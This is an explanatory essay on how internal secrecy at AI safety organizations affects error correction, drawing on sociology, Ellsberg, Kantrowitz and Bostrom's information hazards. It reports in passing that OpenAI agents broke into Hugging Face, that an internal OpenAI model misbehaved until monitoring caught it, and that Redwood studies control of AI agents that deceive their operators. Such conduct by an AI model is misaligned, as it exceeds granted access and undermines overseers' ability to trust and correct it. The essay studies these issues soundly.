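# Internal secrecy in AI safety organizations and its effect on error correction

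## What internal secrecy is and whom it affects

Internal secrecy is the set of limits that an organization's leaders place on what their staff, board or chosen outside reviewers may know, ask or say. Most organizations have some such limits. A company planning a merger tells few employees, and a hospital does not let every clerk read every file. The practice is disputed in artificial intelligence because some of the organizations that build or study the most advanced systems say they exist to make the technology safe. Such a mission-driven organization (a nonprofit or company whose stated purpose is a public good) can be wrong about its systems or plans like any other, and its mistakes could do great harm if they go uncorrected.

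Error correction means noticing that a belief, plan or practice is wrong, telling someone who can act on it, and changing course. Critics of internal secrecy think it slows this process. Its defenders reply that some true information does harm when it spreads, a risk that people in the field call an information hazard, and that avoiding this harm can justify somewhat slower correction. How much secrecy slows correction, and for which kinds of information, is mostly an empirical question.

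### The organizations involved

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) described its mission as making sure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. In 2018 it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results stay inside MIRI unless it decides to release them.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Artificial general intelligence is, roughly, AI as capable as people across most work. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now controls the business, which is a public benefit corporation, meaning it must advance its stated mission as well as earn money.

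Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation that describes itself in *Making AI systems you can rely on* as "an AI safety and research company". Stockholders and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect its directors. Anthropic says the Trust also advises the board and the company's leaders.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

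Redwood Research, another nonprofit, works on "AI control", meaning ways to keep an AI agent in check even if it is trying to deceive the people who run it. It advises Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, according to its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*. In August 2026 its chief scientist and two METR staff members published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. MIRI, OpenAI and Anthropic appear in the debate mostly as organizations that withhold information, while METR and Redwood appear mostly as outsiders to whom the developers have given conditional access.

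### Four things that people call secrecy

People use the one word for at least four practices, and an organization can follow any of them without the others.

The most familiar kind of secrecy is keeping information from the public. Computer scientists ordinarily post their papers publicly online, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI in 2018 as the first prominent group that would no longer publish all of its findings. Secrecy toward the public is different from internal secrecy, and it can even make people inside more open with each other. Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, argued that MIRI's researchers could share ideas among themselves sooner if nobody first had to decide whether the ideas were safe for the world. However, the organization loses the chance for outside experts to catch mistakes in the work it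 withholds.

Under compartmentalization, leaders give each colleague only the information they judge necessary for that person's own task. OpenAI calls this "information tenting". The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*, drawing on Financial Times reporting, described employees who could enter only the projects they were cleared for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, the people working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who had access.

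*Secrecy at Work*, a book by the organization scholars Jana Costas and Christopher Grey, uses the image of walls and corridors for rules like these. A rule that shuts most people out of a secret also sets the route by which the secret may travel. These routes matter as much to error correction as the exclusions do. An engineer shut out of a project may have exactly the experience that would expose a flaw in it, but whether she hears of the flaw depends on whether anyone created a route for the information to reach her.

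Internal secrecy can also affect the board of directors, whose members can overrule or dismiss the chief executive but learn much of what they know about the company from the chief executive. An executive can withhold information from them without any formal policy, simply by leaving it out of a report. This matters a good deal at OpenAI because the Foundation's board appoints the directors of the business, can replace them at any time, and has a committee that oversees safety and security. The Foundation can also halt the release of a model, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the company's change of structure. Directors of the business must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). A board can use its strong formal powers only against dangers it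 has heard about. When the new structure took effect in October 2025, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so the two boards probably had the same gaps in their knowledge.

Exit contracts can restrict what people say after they leave an organization. A person who signs a non-disclosure agreement promises to keep confidential information confidential. A non-disparagement agreement goes further and forbids criticism of the organization, even if every fact in the criticism is already public. In July 2024, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such disclosures. A case from Meta, which is not a safety organization, shows how a contract can restrict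 a former employee. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, formerly Facebook's director of public policy, published a book about her time there, the company enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting it. At a later event in London, she made a show of sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

### From noticing a problem to fixing it

Before a mistake can be corrected, someone has to notice it, say so, and be heard by a person who can act. If any of these steps fails, the mistake stays in place.

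IT Brief UK reported that in 2026 OpenAI gave a limited number of internal users access to a model built to work for long stretches on open-ended tasks, and that monitoring then found behaviour earlier tests had missed. OpenAI halted access, studied the incidents, wrote new tests based on them, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then restored access with restrictions. This is the company's own account, but it fits the defenders' case fairly well, because insiders found the problem and stopped it, and did not need an outsider to correct it.

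Correcting the error required the people watching the model to reach the people who could switch it off. Different kinds of secrecy interfere with this in different ways. Compartmentalization mostly makes problems harder to recognize, because a person with half the evidence may not notice that anything is wrong. Exit contracts make it harder for people who leave to speak about a problem they have seen. When executives withhold information from the board, many people may have seen and discussed the problem, but the board, which has the power to act, still has not heard about it.

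Someone who sees something wrong can raise it in several ways. The easiest is to disagree openly, in a meeting or on the company's chat system, where a colleague can show within minutes that the worry is mistaken or add a second observation to it. This only works while people believe they will not suffer for it. A chilling effect occurs when people stay silent because of what they have seen happen to others who spoke up. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said they feared that the company's communications about their dismissals had had this effect. OpenAI maintained that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

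Staff can also bypass their managers and go to the board, which can act without first persuading the chief executive.

Whistleblowing is disclosure by an insider of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organization. In the experience of Transformer's writer, a journalist who worked on the Edward Snowden documents, insiders usually raise a concern informally, generally more than once, and almost all then try an official channel before they approach the press or legislators. Leaks therefore tend to come some time after the first insider knew of the problem. Transformer also points out that dangerous systems may exist inside a company long before their release, when only insiders can notice them. Executives, for their part, worry that staff will give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

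In an outside review, a developer gives a third-party assessor, such as METR, access to its models or records so that the assessor can judge their safety. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organizations would become "embedded assessors". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" two months earlier, and researchers told NPR that the arrangement fell well short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). One of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Reviewers working under such terms face internal secrecy much as employees do.

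The last channel is to resign and say why. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic insiders had alarmed members of Congress within days. The speaker of the New York City Council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on October 5, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026). A public resignation can therefore reach lawmakers, but the person who resigns loses the inside view they would need to see the next problem. Coxon's warning was about the race to build more powerful AI, which was not a secret, so his case doesn't show whether secrecy had blocked the other channels.

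### Why a safety mission cuts both ways

AI safety organizations are unusual in having a reason for secrecy that a fair-minded outsider might accept. Research on how to control a powerful system may also help someone build one. Soares thought it very hard to predict which of MIRI's insights would have that effect, and concluded that the institute should be slow to release them. OpenAI similarly wrote in its charter, a statement of its principles, that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" (quoted by Axios in 2018). A company that holds the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that make up the trained system) also has good reason to protect them from theft.

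Organizations also keep internal secrets for ordinary commercial reasons. The Decoder reported that OpenAI tightened its internal access rules after accusations that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to develop its own. A rule that only cleared staff may discuss a project can protect both the public from misuse and the company from its competitors, and nobody can tell from the rule alone which purpose its makers mainly had in mind.

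The mission also gives staff a reason to trust leaders who withhold information. Anthropic lists "Put the mission first" among its values, calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions", and asks people to assume good intentions even when they disagree. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), all candidates have a culture interview that includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. Someone who has passed that interview, and believes their colleagues have too, may well accept "we can't tell you, for safety reasons" when a bank employee would want to know more.

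*Legitimating Organizational Secrecy*, a study of downsizing, found that managers justified concealment with stories about the organization's own values and ways of working, and that these stories helped people set aside their moral doubts collectively as well as individually. Job cuts are very different from AI safety work, so the study only makes the mechanism plausible there. Selecting for belief in the mission may also make people more likely to object, because those who would give up money for a cause have less to lose by objecting when their leaders stray from it. Coxon, for example, worked at Anthropic.

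### What would count as evidence

To show that secrecy slowed a correction, one needs to establish when someone inside the organization knew of the problem, when the organization acted, and why secrecy is to blame for the delay.

Suppose an engineer writes to a colleague in March that a monitoring tool misses some kinds of bad behaviour by the company's models, and the company repairs the tool six months later. If the team in charge of the tool never saw the message because they lacked clearance for the project, secrecy is a good explanation for the delay. If they read it in March and thought it unimportant, they made an ordinary misjudgement. If the repair took six months of hard work, nobody was slow. Even if secrecy caused the delay, the leaders may have been right to keep the secret if wider knowledge would have done more harm than the delay.

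After a disaster, it is easy to mistake an early suspicion for knowledge, or the announcement of a change for the change itself. In July 2024, the press reported a complaint that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements hindered staff from going to regulators, and OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October. But someone inside may have seen the problem long before July, and publishing a policy is different from rewriting a contract. The three months between these dates measure at most how the company responded to one round of bad press. Determining whether secrecy had delayed a correction before then requires an earlier date from internal documents or from people who were there.

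The cases are a biased sample because outsiders learn only of secrets that leaked, came out in court, or that an organization chose to disclose. Mistakes that stayed hidden and disasters that secrecy may have prevented leave no dates to compare. If a similar organization with fewer internal limits on sharing information caught the same mistake much sooner, or just as late, comparing the two gives better evidence than either case alone.

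## Theories of how secrecy blocks correction

Most theories of how secrecy interferes with error correction come from writing about governments, armies or secret societies. Some explain why fewer people notice a problem, and others why those who notice keep quiet or why leaders don't listen. Hardly any of these writers measured the effect, so their theories are mostly useful for suggesting where to look for delays.

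### Fewer people who might notice

The simplest argument is that people are less likely to notice a flaw in a plan when fewer of them know about the plan. Suppose each person who knows about a flawed plan has a 5% chance of seeing the flaw, independently of everyone else. If 50 people know about the plan, the chance that at least one of them sees the flaw is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If leaders allow only 5 people to know about it, the chance is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

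Someone who sees the flaw also has to mention it. If only one in five of the people who see it speak up, each person's chance of seeing and mentioning it is 1%. The chance that anyone mentions it then falls to 39% in a group of 50 and 5% in a group of five.

On these numbers, ten people who always speak up are about as likely to catch the flaw as fifty people of whom only one in five speaks up. This gives defenders of secrecy some support, because a small group that talks freely, as Nate Soares hoped MIRI's researchers would, may catch more flaws than a large, timid one. Five people could also match the original fifty if they were unusually well placed to see the flaw, but each would need a 40% chance of seeing it.

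The calculation assumes that each person's chance of seeing the flaw is independent of whether the others miss it. This is rarely true among colleagues. People who trained in the same field, read the same essays and passed the same interview about the mission tend to find the same assumptions obvious, so they may well all miss a flaw in one of them. Leaders make this worse if they share secret work with the colleagues they trust most, who are often the ones who already agree with them.

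Suppose that nobody on staff can see half of all flaws, because those flaws lie in an assumption they all share, and that each person has a 10% chance of seeing any other flaw. Each person still catches 5% of flaws on average, but fifty people together now catch only 50%, down from 92% when each had an independent 5% chance of seeing any flaw. Five people catch 20%, down from 23%. The larger group loses far more because its advantage depended on each additional person seeing flaws that the others had missed. An organization whose staff think alike therefore gains less from telling all of them about a plan, and needs outsiders more. Even staff who know different things may not share what they know, a problem that psychologists study in "hidden-profile" experiments.

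### How keeping a secret changes people

In a 1906 essay on secrecy and secret societies, the German sociologist Georg Simmel proposed that people value a possession more when they know others must do without it, so a secret gains value from the exclusion, whatever its content. Children boast of knowing something others don't, even when there is nothing to know. Simmel thought this led people into the typical error of believing that everything secret must be important. Insiders may therefore give a claim extra weight because so few people have seen it, although that is a reason to trust it less.

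Simmel also explained why secret societies avoid arguments. Members depend on each other's silence, and any quarrel might end in betrayal, so everyone has a selfish reason to avoid conflict. He added that a small group reaches agreement more easily when it meets in secret. This ease of agreement is convenient for the group, but it makes a member who objects look like a threat to everyone else.

One of his examples of extreme compartmentalization is the Omladina, a Czech secret order that came to light in a trial in 1893. It divided its leaders into "thumbs" and "fingers". Each thumb directed four fingers, who knew each other but not the fingers under any other thumb. Only the first thumb, called the dictator, knew all the other thumbs. If two fingers in different groups each had half the evidence of a mistake, they could combine it only through the dictator, and if the mistake was the dictator's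 own, they probably never would. Engineers at an AI company, by contrast, know who their colleagues are and can ask them questions, though the colleagues may not answer.

Simmel described secrecy as a protection that young movements need until they are strong enough to do without it, as the early Christians needed it while the Roman state persecuted them. He did not think it was wrong in itself. The secret societies he described claimed a member's whole life, and few people belonged to more than one. An AI researcher who has friends at rival companies and a reputation in the wider field should be less susceptible to these pressures.

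Costas and Grey (2014) study similar effects in ordinary workplaces. They distinguish formal secrecy, which rests on rules and law, from informal secrecy, such as confidential gossip, and argue that both affect people's identity and their power over each other. Keeping secrets can create an in-group and an out-group. Someone admitted to the in-group may come to think of herself as a person who can be trusted with serious matters. If she takes an awkward question to a colleague outside the group, she risks her place in it and her idea of herself, even if no rule forbids the question.

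The same two scholars argue in *Secrecy at Work* that secrecy is part of every organization. They also maintain that formal secrecy does not follow clear principles or functional need. This second claim is awkward for people who defend secrecy on safety grounds, because if it is right, what an AI company keeps from its staff will not match what would be dangerous for them to know. Some information will be secret out of habit, or because of who happened to be present when a project began.

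Daniel Ellsberg, the American defence analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, described how secrets affect a person's ability to listen. In late 1968 he warned Henry Kissinger, the incoming national security adviser, about the fifteen or twenty special clearances he would soon receive. Ellsberg predicted that Kissinger would at first feel excited by the new information, and then foolish for having written about the same subjects without it. Within weeks he would start to think everyone without the clearances was a fool.

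Ellsberg told Kissinger that after someone gains access to secret information, it becomes very hard for him to learn from people without clearance. "You'll become incapable of learning from most people in the world," he said. In Ellsberg's account, when someone without clearance gives advice, the insider wonders whether that person would say the same thing if they knew what he knows. This is so tiring that he eventually stops listening. He also has to lie to such people about what he knows, so he begins to think mainly about what he wants them to believe.

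Ellsberg was describing himself as well as his superiors and colleagues, so his account is good evidence of what the experience is like but weak evidence of how common it is. The insider's question is sensible, since advice from someone who lacks a crucial fact may be worthless. Insiders go wrong when they also dismiss the parts of the advice that do not depend on the secret. Someone who has never heard of an unreleased AI model can still be right that the company's monitoring tool has a bug.

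The philosopher Sissela Bok raised a more general version of this worry in *Secrets* (1982). She defined keeping a secret from someone as intentionally blocking information or evidence from reaching them, and she did not presume secrecy to be wrong, though she did presume that lying was (Lee, in *Bok*, quotes both passages). But she also wrote that secrecy "both protects and thwarts moral perception, reasoning, and choice" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). People need some privacy to think and plan, but if they never have to explain a belief to anyone who might disagree, they lose the chance to find out what is wrong with it. They may sincerely hold a stereotyped picture of a problem for years.

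Bok added that secret practices tend to spread and invite abuse. She worried most about secrecy among powerful people, who can harm others without hearing from them. On her account, an AI company confident of its good intentions would still have a problem, because good intentions do not replace the criticism that secrecy blocks.

### Secrecy as a defence against criticism

Max Weber, the German sociologist who wrote the classic account of bureaucracy, thought that officials had a plainer motive. Their expertise already gives them an advantage over everyone else, and they try to increase it by keeping what they know and intend to themselves. He accepted that diplomats and soldiers need some secrets, but wrote that officials defend the "official secret" fanatically far beyond those areas to hide what they know and do from criticism (Harper's, *Weber*, 2009). In a related passage quoted in the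 sociologist Kieran Healy's *Official Secrets* (2006), Weber calls the official secret "the product of the striving for power".

Weber gave the example of the Prussian church authorities, who threatened to discipline pastors for letting outsiders see official reprimands. The reprimands contained nothing dangerous, but the authorities did not want to be open to criticism.

One could test Weber's theory by looking at what an organization keeps secret. Secrets kept for safety should mostly be about things that would help someone do harm, such as model weights or a method for making a weapon, while secrets kept for the reason Weber gave should mostly be about things that would embarrass the organization's leaders. The test is imperfect because an unrepaired security hole is both dangerous and embarrassing, but a company that guards its weights closely and reports its own failures promptly would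 be evidence against his theory.

Weber also noticed that this kind of secrecy can hurt the person at the top. He thought an absolute monarch was more helpless against his officials than a constitutional king, because he depends on them for all his information, while the king also hears public criticism of what they do. Frederick the Great's decrees to abolish serfdom came to nothing because his officials ignored them. The board of a secretive company is in much the same position as an absolute monarch, because it has little outside criticism to compare with what the chief executive tells it.

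The way an organization divides its work can also keep problems hidden, even when nobody has a motive to hide them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this structural secrecy.

### Why people who see a problem keep quiet

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organization that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Leaders take a complaint more seriously when the person making it might leave. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which Hirschman thought was often useful because it keeps the people who care most inside long enough to complain.

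The effect changes when members lose a lot by leaving. If the organization punishes people who go, members may not dare to threaten to leave, and their complaints lose force. Those who sacrificed a lot to join may also be slow to admit to themselves that anything is wrong. An employee of an AI company may stand to lose valuable shares, close friends and a part in work she considers historic. A non-disparagement agreement adds to these losses by requiring her to give up criticizing the company as a condition of leaving.

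Hirschman observed that people cannot always escape a problem by leaving. Someone can simply stop buying a bad car, but an official who resigns over a foreign policy still has to live with that policy. Such an official may stay however bad things get, thinking he can prevent something worse. This is especially relevant to AI safety, because a researcher who believes that a mistake at her company could endanger everyone cannot protect herself by resigning. She may reasonably decide to stay and save her objections for when they will count most.

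James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy under President Johnson, described in a 1968 article how this reasoning had silenced officials during the Vietnam War. They wanted to keep their "effectiveness", meaning their standing with the people who made decisions, so they let one issue pass to be heard on the next. Hearing from the known doubters became routine. George Ball, an under secretary of state, was regularly invited to argue against escalation. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right and let his colleagues feel that they had heard the other side, while the escalation continued.

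Ball spoke and the others listened, so it is not obvious what went wrong. Hirschman argued that a dissenter with an official role becomes predictable, which lets colleagues discount his views in advance. Thomson acknowledged that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent. The pattern sounds familiar to some people in AI. A former OpenAI employee who read Thomson's account recalled being known there as outspoken, yet often holding back things that seemed true and important for fear of losing credibility.

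Secrecy makes it harder for an official to dissent. An official who disagrees about a public matter can try to persuade other departments, experts or newspapers. If the matter is secret, he can try to persuade only the few people who know about it, and he needs to keep their good opinion.

People may also keep quiet about something that everyone already knows. *Secrecy at Work* calls this public or open secrecy, and distinguishes it from secrecy that rests on rules or on trust. In the example of the fifty colleagues, all fifty have seen the flaw but none mentions it, so giving more people clearance would not help.

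### *The Weapon of Openness*

The fullest argument that secrecy prevents the correction of mistakes is in the essay *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989). Arthur Kantrowitz was an engineering professor at Dartmouth College and a former chairman of an industrial research laboratory. He took his title from the physicist Niels Bohr, who had called openness the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz used "openness" to mean public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepted that openness also helps a country's adversaries, but thought it helps the open country more over a long peacetime rivalry. He was writing about the development of military technology and did not object to keeping submarine positions secret.

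Kantrowitz started from the philosopher Karl Popper's description of science as trial and the elimination of error. Trial requires someone to listen to unexpected ideas. Kantrowitz held that a new idea rarely wins inside a hierarchy, so its inventor usually has to persuade outsiders first. Secrecy makes this much harder, whether or not the inventor works inside the project.

He distinguished two kinds of error. People can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone powerful. Powerful people want to keep a cherished error for reasons of prestige, politics or money, so they fight its removal. In open science the fight takes place in meetings and journals. In a secret project, he wrote, "it almost inevitably becomes a political battle", and the side with more political strength wins, although both sides still use scientific language.

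An engineer at an AI company who finds that a script has been counting some test results twice can tell the person who wrote it, who can fix it that afternoon whether or not the project is secret. But if she finds that the safety method on which the research director built his reputation does not work, the director will probably dispute her results, and she will need other experts to check them and take her side. If only eight people may know about the project and the director chose all eight, she is likely to lose the dispute even if she is right.

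A company's speed at fixing ordinary errors is therefore not good evidence of how it handles errors that powerful people want to keep. OpenAI made a real correction when it halted its misbehaving internal model in 2026, but nothing in the company's account suggests that anyone powerful wanted to keep the mistake. Kantrowitz also expected secrecy to do less harm when a project takes a small, well-understood step, because the project can mostly follow its plan. A large step involves research, so it depends on finding errors that nobody foresaw. Building AI systems more capable than any before them is surely a large step.

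President Reagan's 1982 order on classified information forbade officials to classify anything to conceal crimes, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. Kantrowitz read this as a convenient list of the corrupt purposes for which officials use secrecy. He argued that the abuse spreads because people see a colleague hide a mistake successfully and go unpunished, and then do the same. As more people do it, the rule becomes harder to enforce and the abuse spreads faster.

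Because this takes time, he thought secrecy could be an effective tactic for a short period. The scientific organizations that the United States created at the start of the Second World War recruited people from open science, who did not tolerate using secrecy to get ahead. He was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with a long-established secrecy system. An AI company that recruits from universities and then becomes secretive might similarly do well for some years, and its leaders might conclude that secrecy does no harm.

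Kantrowitz's best evidence came from cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open research on codes by a handful of mathematicians, partly because it could reveal to other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that, if so, a few people with no access to secrets could find things that large secret agencies abroad had missed, and he saw no reason why the NSA should be different.

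He proposed using this in what he called uncoupled open programs, which would be cheap, unclassified research projects on the science behind a secret programme. The people running them would have no access to the secret programme and so could not leak its secrets. In missile defence, for example, the military would keep the design of a particular decoy secret, while outside scientists openly studied whether a defender can tell decoys from warheads at all. Researchers who test safety methods on publicly available AI models already do something like this for AI companies, whether or not the companies want it.

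The essay has few cases and no systematic comparison. Kantrowitz argues that technology developed fastest where there was most openness, in Western Europe and America during the industrial revolution, but those societies differed from others in many other ways. He also warned readers that researchers like himself are biased towards openness because they are rewarded for publishing. He was mostly concerned with secrecy toward the public. A company could publish nothing and still let any employee criticize any project, which would give the engineer in the example hundreds of possible allies. His argument about cherished errors should apply most strongly where leaders also keep their own staff from knowing about each other's work.

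### Whether the damage grows with time

In an online discussion of the essay, Gregory Lewis, who works on biosecurity, agreed that a secret organization probably reasons worse and is more prone to corruption than an open one, other things being equal. But he doubted that these problems keep growing. The NSA, the big defence contractors and the Pentagon's research agency have all done secret work for decades, and he saw no sign that they were dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The NSA also seems to have discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before anyone published it.

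The disagreement matters in practice because, if the harm from secrecy stays roughly constant, leaders can weigh it against the benefits and continue for as long as the benefits are larger. But a policy that was right at the start will become wrong if the harm grows, and secrecy will have impaired the judgement of the people who need to notice the change.

Lewis conceded that the history is hard to interpret, because larger budgets could have offset growing damage. He thought that those who claim steady decay should have to show it, and nobody in the discussion did. But survival is also weak evidence of good judgement, since a government agency does not go bankrupt when it is wrong. The decades of secret work are evidence against inevitable collapse, though they are compatible with steady and quite large harm.

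Private companies are a harder case for Kantrowitz, because they routinely develop new products in secret and many do it very well. Weber had noticed part of the explanation, writing that an official who gets his statistics wrong suffers no direct loss, while a business that miscalculates loses money and may fail. Commercial secrets also tend not to last long. A phone maker may hide its next model for two or three years, but customers find its faults once they start using it.

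Customers help AI companies find mistakes in the products they sell. Millions of people use the companies' chatbots and complain when the answers are bad. But no customer can tell a company that its plan for controlling a much more capable future system is mistaken, and the company will not lose money over the plan until it has built the system.

*Secret Innovation*, a study of national security research, models a case in which secrecy helps new ideas get a hearing, contrary to the common view that organizations innovate more when colleagues share ideas openly. Managers in an open institution may refuse even a small trial of a risky idea because they would face the political consequences if it failed. Researchers who can work in secret run the trial at their own risk and return with evidence. In the model, they may do this even when they and their managers want exactly the same thing.

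The study's two cases, both from the early Cold War, are CORONA, which produced the first American reconnaissance satellites, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control. They suggest that secrecy can help people start unusual projects, good or bad, but can also make the bad ones harder to stop. In MKULTRA, the CIA gave people drugs without their knowledge, and the project went on for years without outsiders who could object.

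### Training powerful AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, applied several of these arguments to AI in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expected a company that built artificial general intelligence to keep it secret by default for some months while using it to speed up its own research. Only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams would know what the newest systems could do.

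Kokotajlo's main worry about secrecy was that a very small group would decide whether AI systems were safe, under pressure to stay ahead of rivals, while most of the experts who might find a flaw would not know there was anything to examine. He also objected that secrecy would give enormous power to the few people who knew. A system that a company uses only internally has no customers to find its faults, so the usual defence of private companies, that customers will expose their mistakes, does not apply.

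Kokotajlo once accepted the objection that openness would make rivals race harder. He came to think that they would race about as hard in any case, and that the Chinese government would probably find out anyway, much as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project. If so, secrecy would mostly keep the information from people who could have helped. This argument is more convincing for an account of what a system can do and why its developers think it safe than for the system's weights or training methods. Critics could do a lot with such an account, but a rival could not use it to build a copy.

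A company might also reply that it no longer needs many people, because it can set thousands of AI agents to look for flaws. The agents would find many ordinary errors, but copies of one model probably share more blind spots than fifty colleagues do, so each extra copy may add very little. The company would also be relying on the judgement of the systems whose safety was in question.

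## The case for secrecy

Defenders of secrecy worry that dangerous information could reach people who would misuse it. An accurate description of a weapon is as useful to a terrorist as to a safety reviewer, and an organization cannot take it back after publishing it.

### How true information does harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied much of the vocabulary for this worry. It classifies information hazards, the risks that come from spreading true information.

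A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. The weights of a powerful AI model are similar, because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

An idea hazard can arise without such detail. A skilled engineer who hears that nuclear fission can power a bomb may be able to work out the rest. Bostrom added that merely showing that something is possible can help others, because they then know their efforts are likely to succeed. A rival AI company could avoid months of failed experiments by learning which of ten training methods had worked, even if it never saw any code.

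Attention hazards arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, most of them poor, and can learn where to look from defenders' discussion of their worst weakness. This complicates error correction, because a good internal critique of a safety system also shows how to defeat it.

A template hazard comes from an example that others may copy. Bostrom had in mind both bad role models and ways of organizing work that a competitor might imitate. If an AI company skipped part of its safety testing and still launched a successful product, other companies might skip it too.

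Bostrom catalogued these harms without estimating how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He thought the best response was often to do nothing, and that when partial information is the danger, the remedy may be to provide more. Clumsy suppression can also backfire. *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considered rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also quoted Kantrowitz on what insiders gain from secrecy, and warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

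### The unilateralist's curse

Telling staff everything and trusting each of them to judge what is safe to release can go wrong even when everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Suppose five people can each release a harmful finding, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The finding stays secret only if all five judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that it gets out is 41%. With fifty people, that chance is more than 99%. In general, if N people each have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

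The chance that at least one of fifty colleagues notices a flaw in a plan follows the same formula as the chance that at least one wrongly releases something, so adding people raises both. A mistaken objection may take up an hour of discussion, but nobody can undo a mistaken release. An organization should therefore want many people to be able to object and few to be able to publish. These goals are hard to combine because people who know enough about a plan to object to it usually know enough to leak it.

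The 41% depends on the five people making their mistakes independently. If they think so much alike that they always make the same mistakes, the figure falls to 10%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The five could discuss the finding first, although this doesn't help if telling the others would itself be dangerous. Someone tempted to act alone could demand stronger evidence before going ahead, because if nobody else has acted, she is probably the most optimistic of the group. They could also hold a vote and abide by the result. With the same 10% error rate, a majority of the five would wrongly approve the release less than 1% of the time.

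A rule that requires everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If each of the five has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless finding for a dangerous one, and any of them can block its release, they will keep 41% of harmless findings secret.

Whistleblowing is the obvious difficulty for this argument. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues discuss his case and concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, though they suspect that people remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasises their concession about history.

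The model assumes that everyone is acting for the common good and is as likely to overestimate the value of a release as to underestimate it. This is a fair assumption about five biologists deciding whether to publish the details of a dangerous virus, but five executives deciding whether to reveal that they broke a promise all have a reason to prefer silence. The curse is therefore a much better argument against one person releasing a dangerous recipe without the others' agreement than against one person reporting misconduct.

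### Szilard and the fission papers

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, saw that if each split released more neutrons, those neutrons might split other atoms in a chain reaction and make a bomb possible. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

When Szilard put this to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's 1976 history of the campaign, *Scientists with a secret*. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard later recalled that both of them had wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

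By mid-March their experiments at Columbia had shown that fission releases neutrons, probably about two each time. That same week German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. Then Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its own finding that fission releases neutrons.

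Szilard's friends telegraphed a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, which would record who had discovered what but delay publication. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

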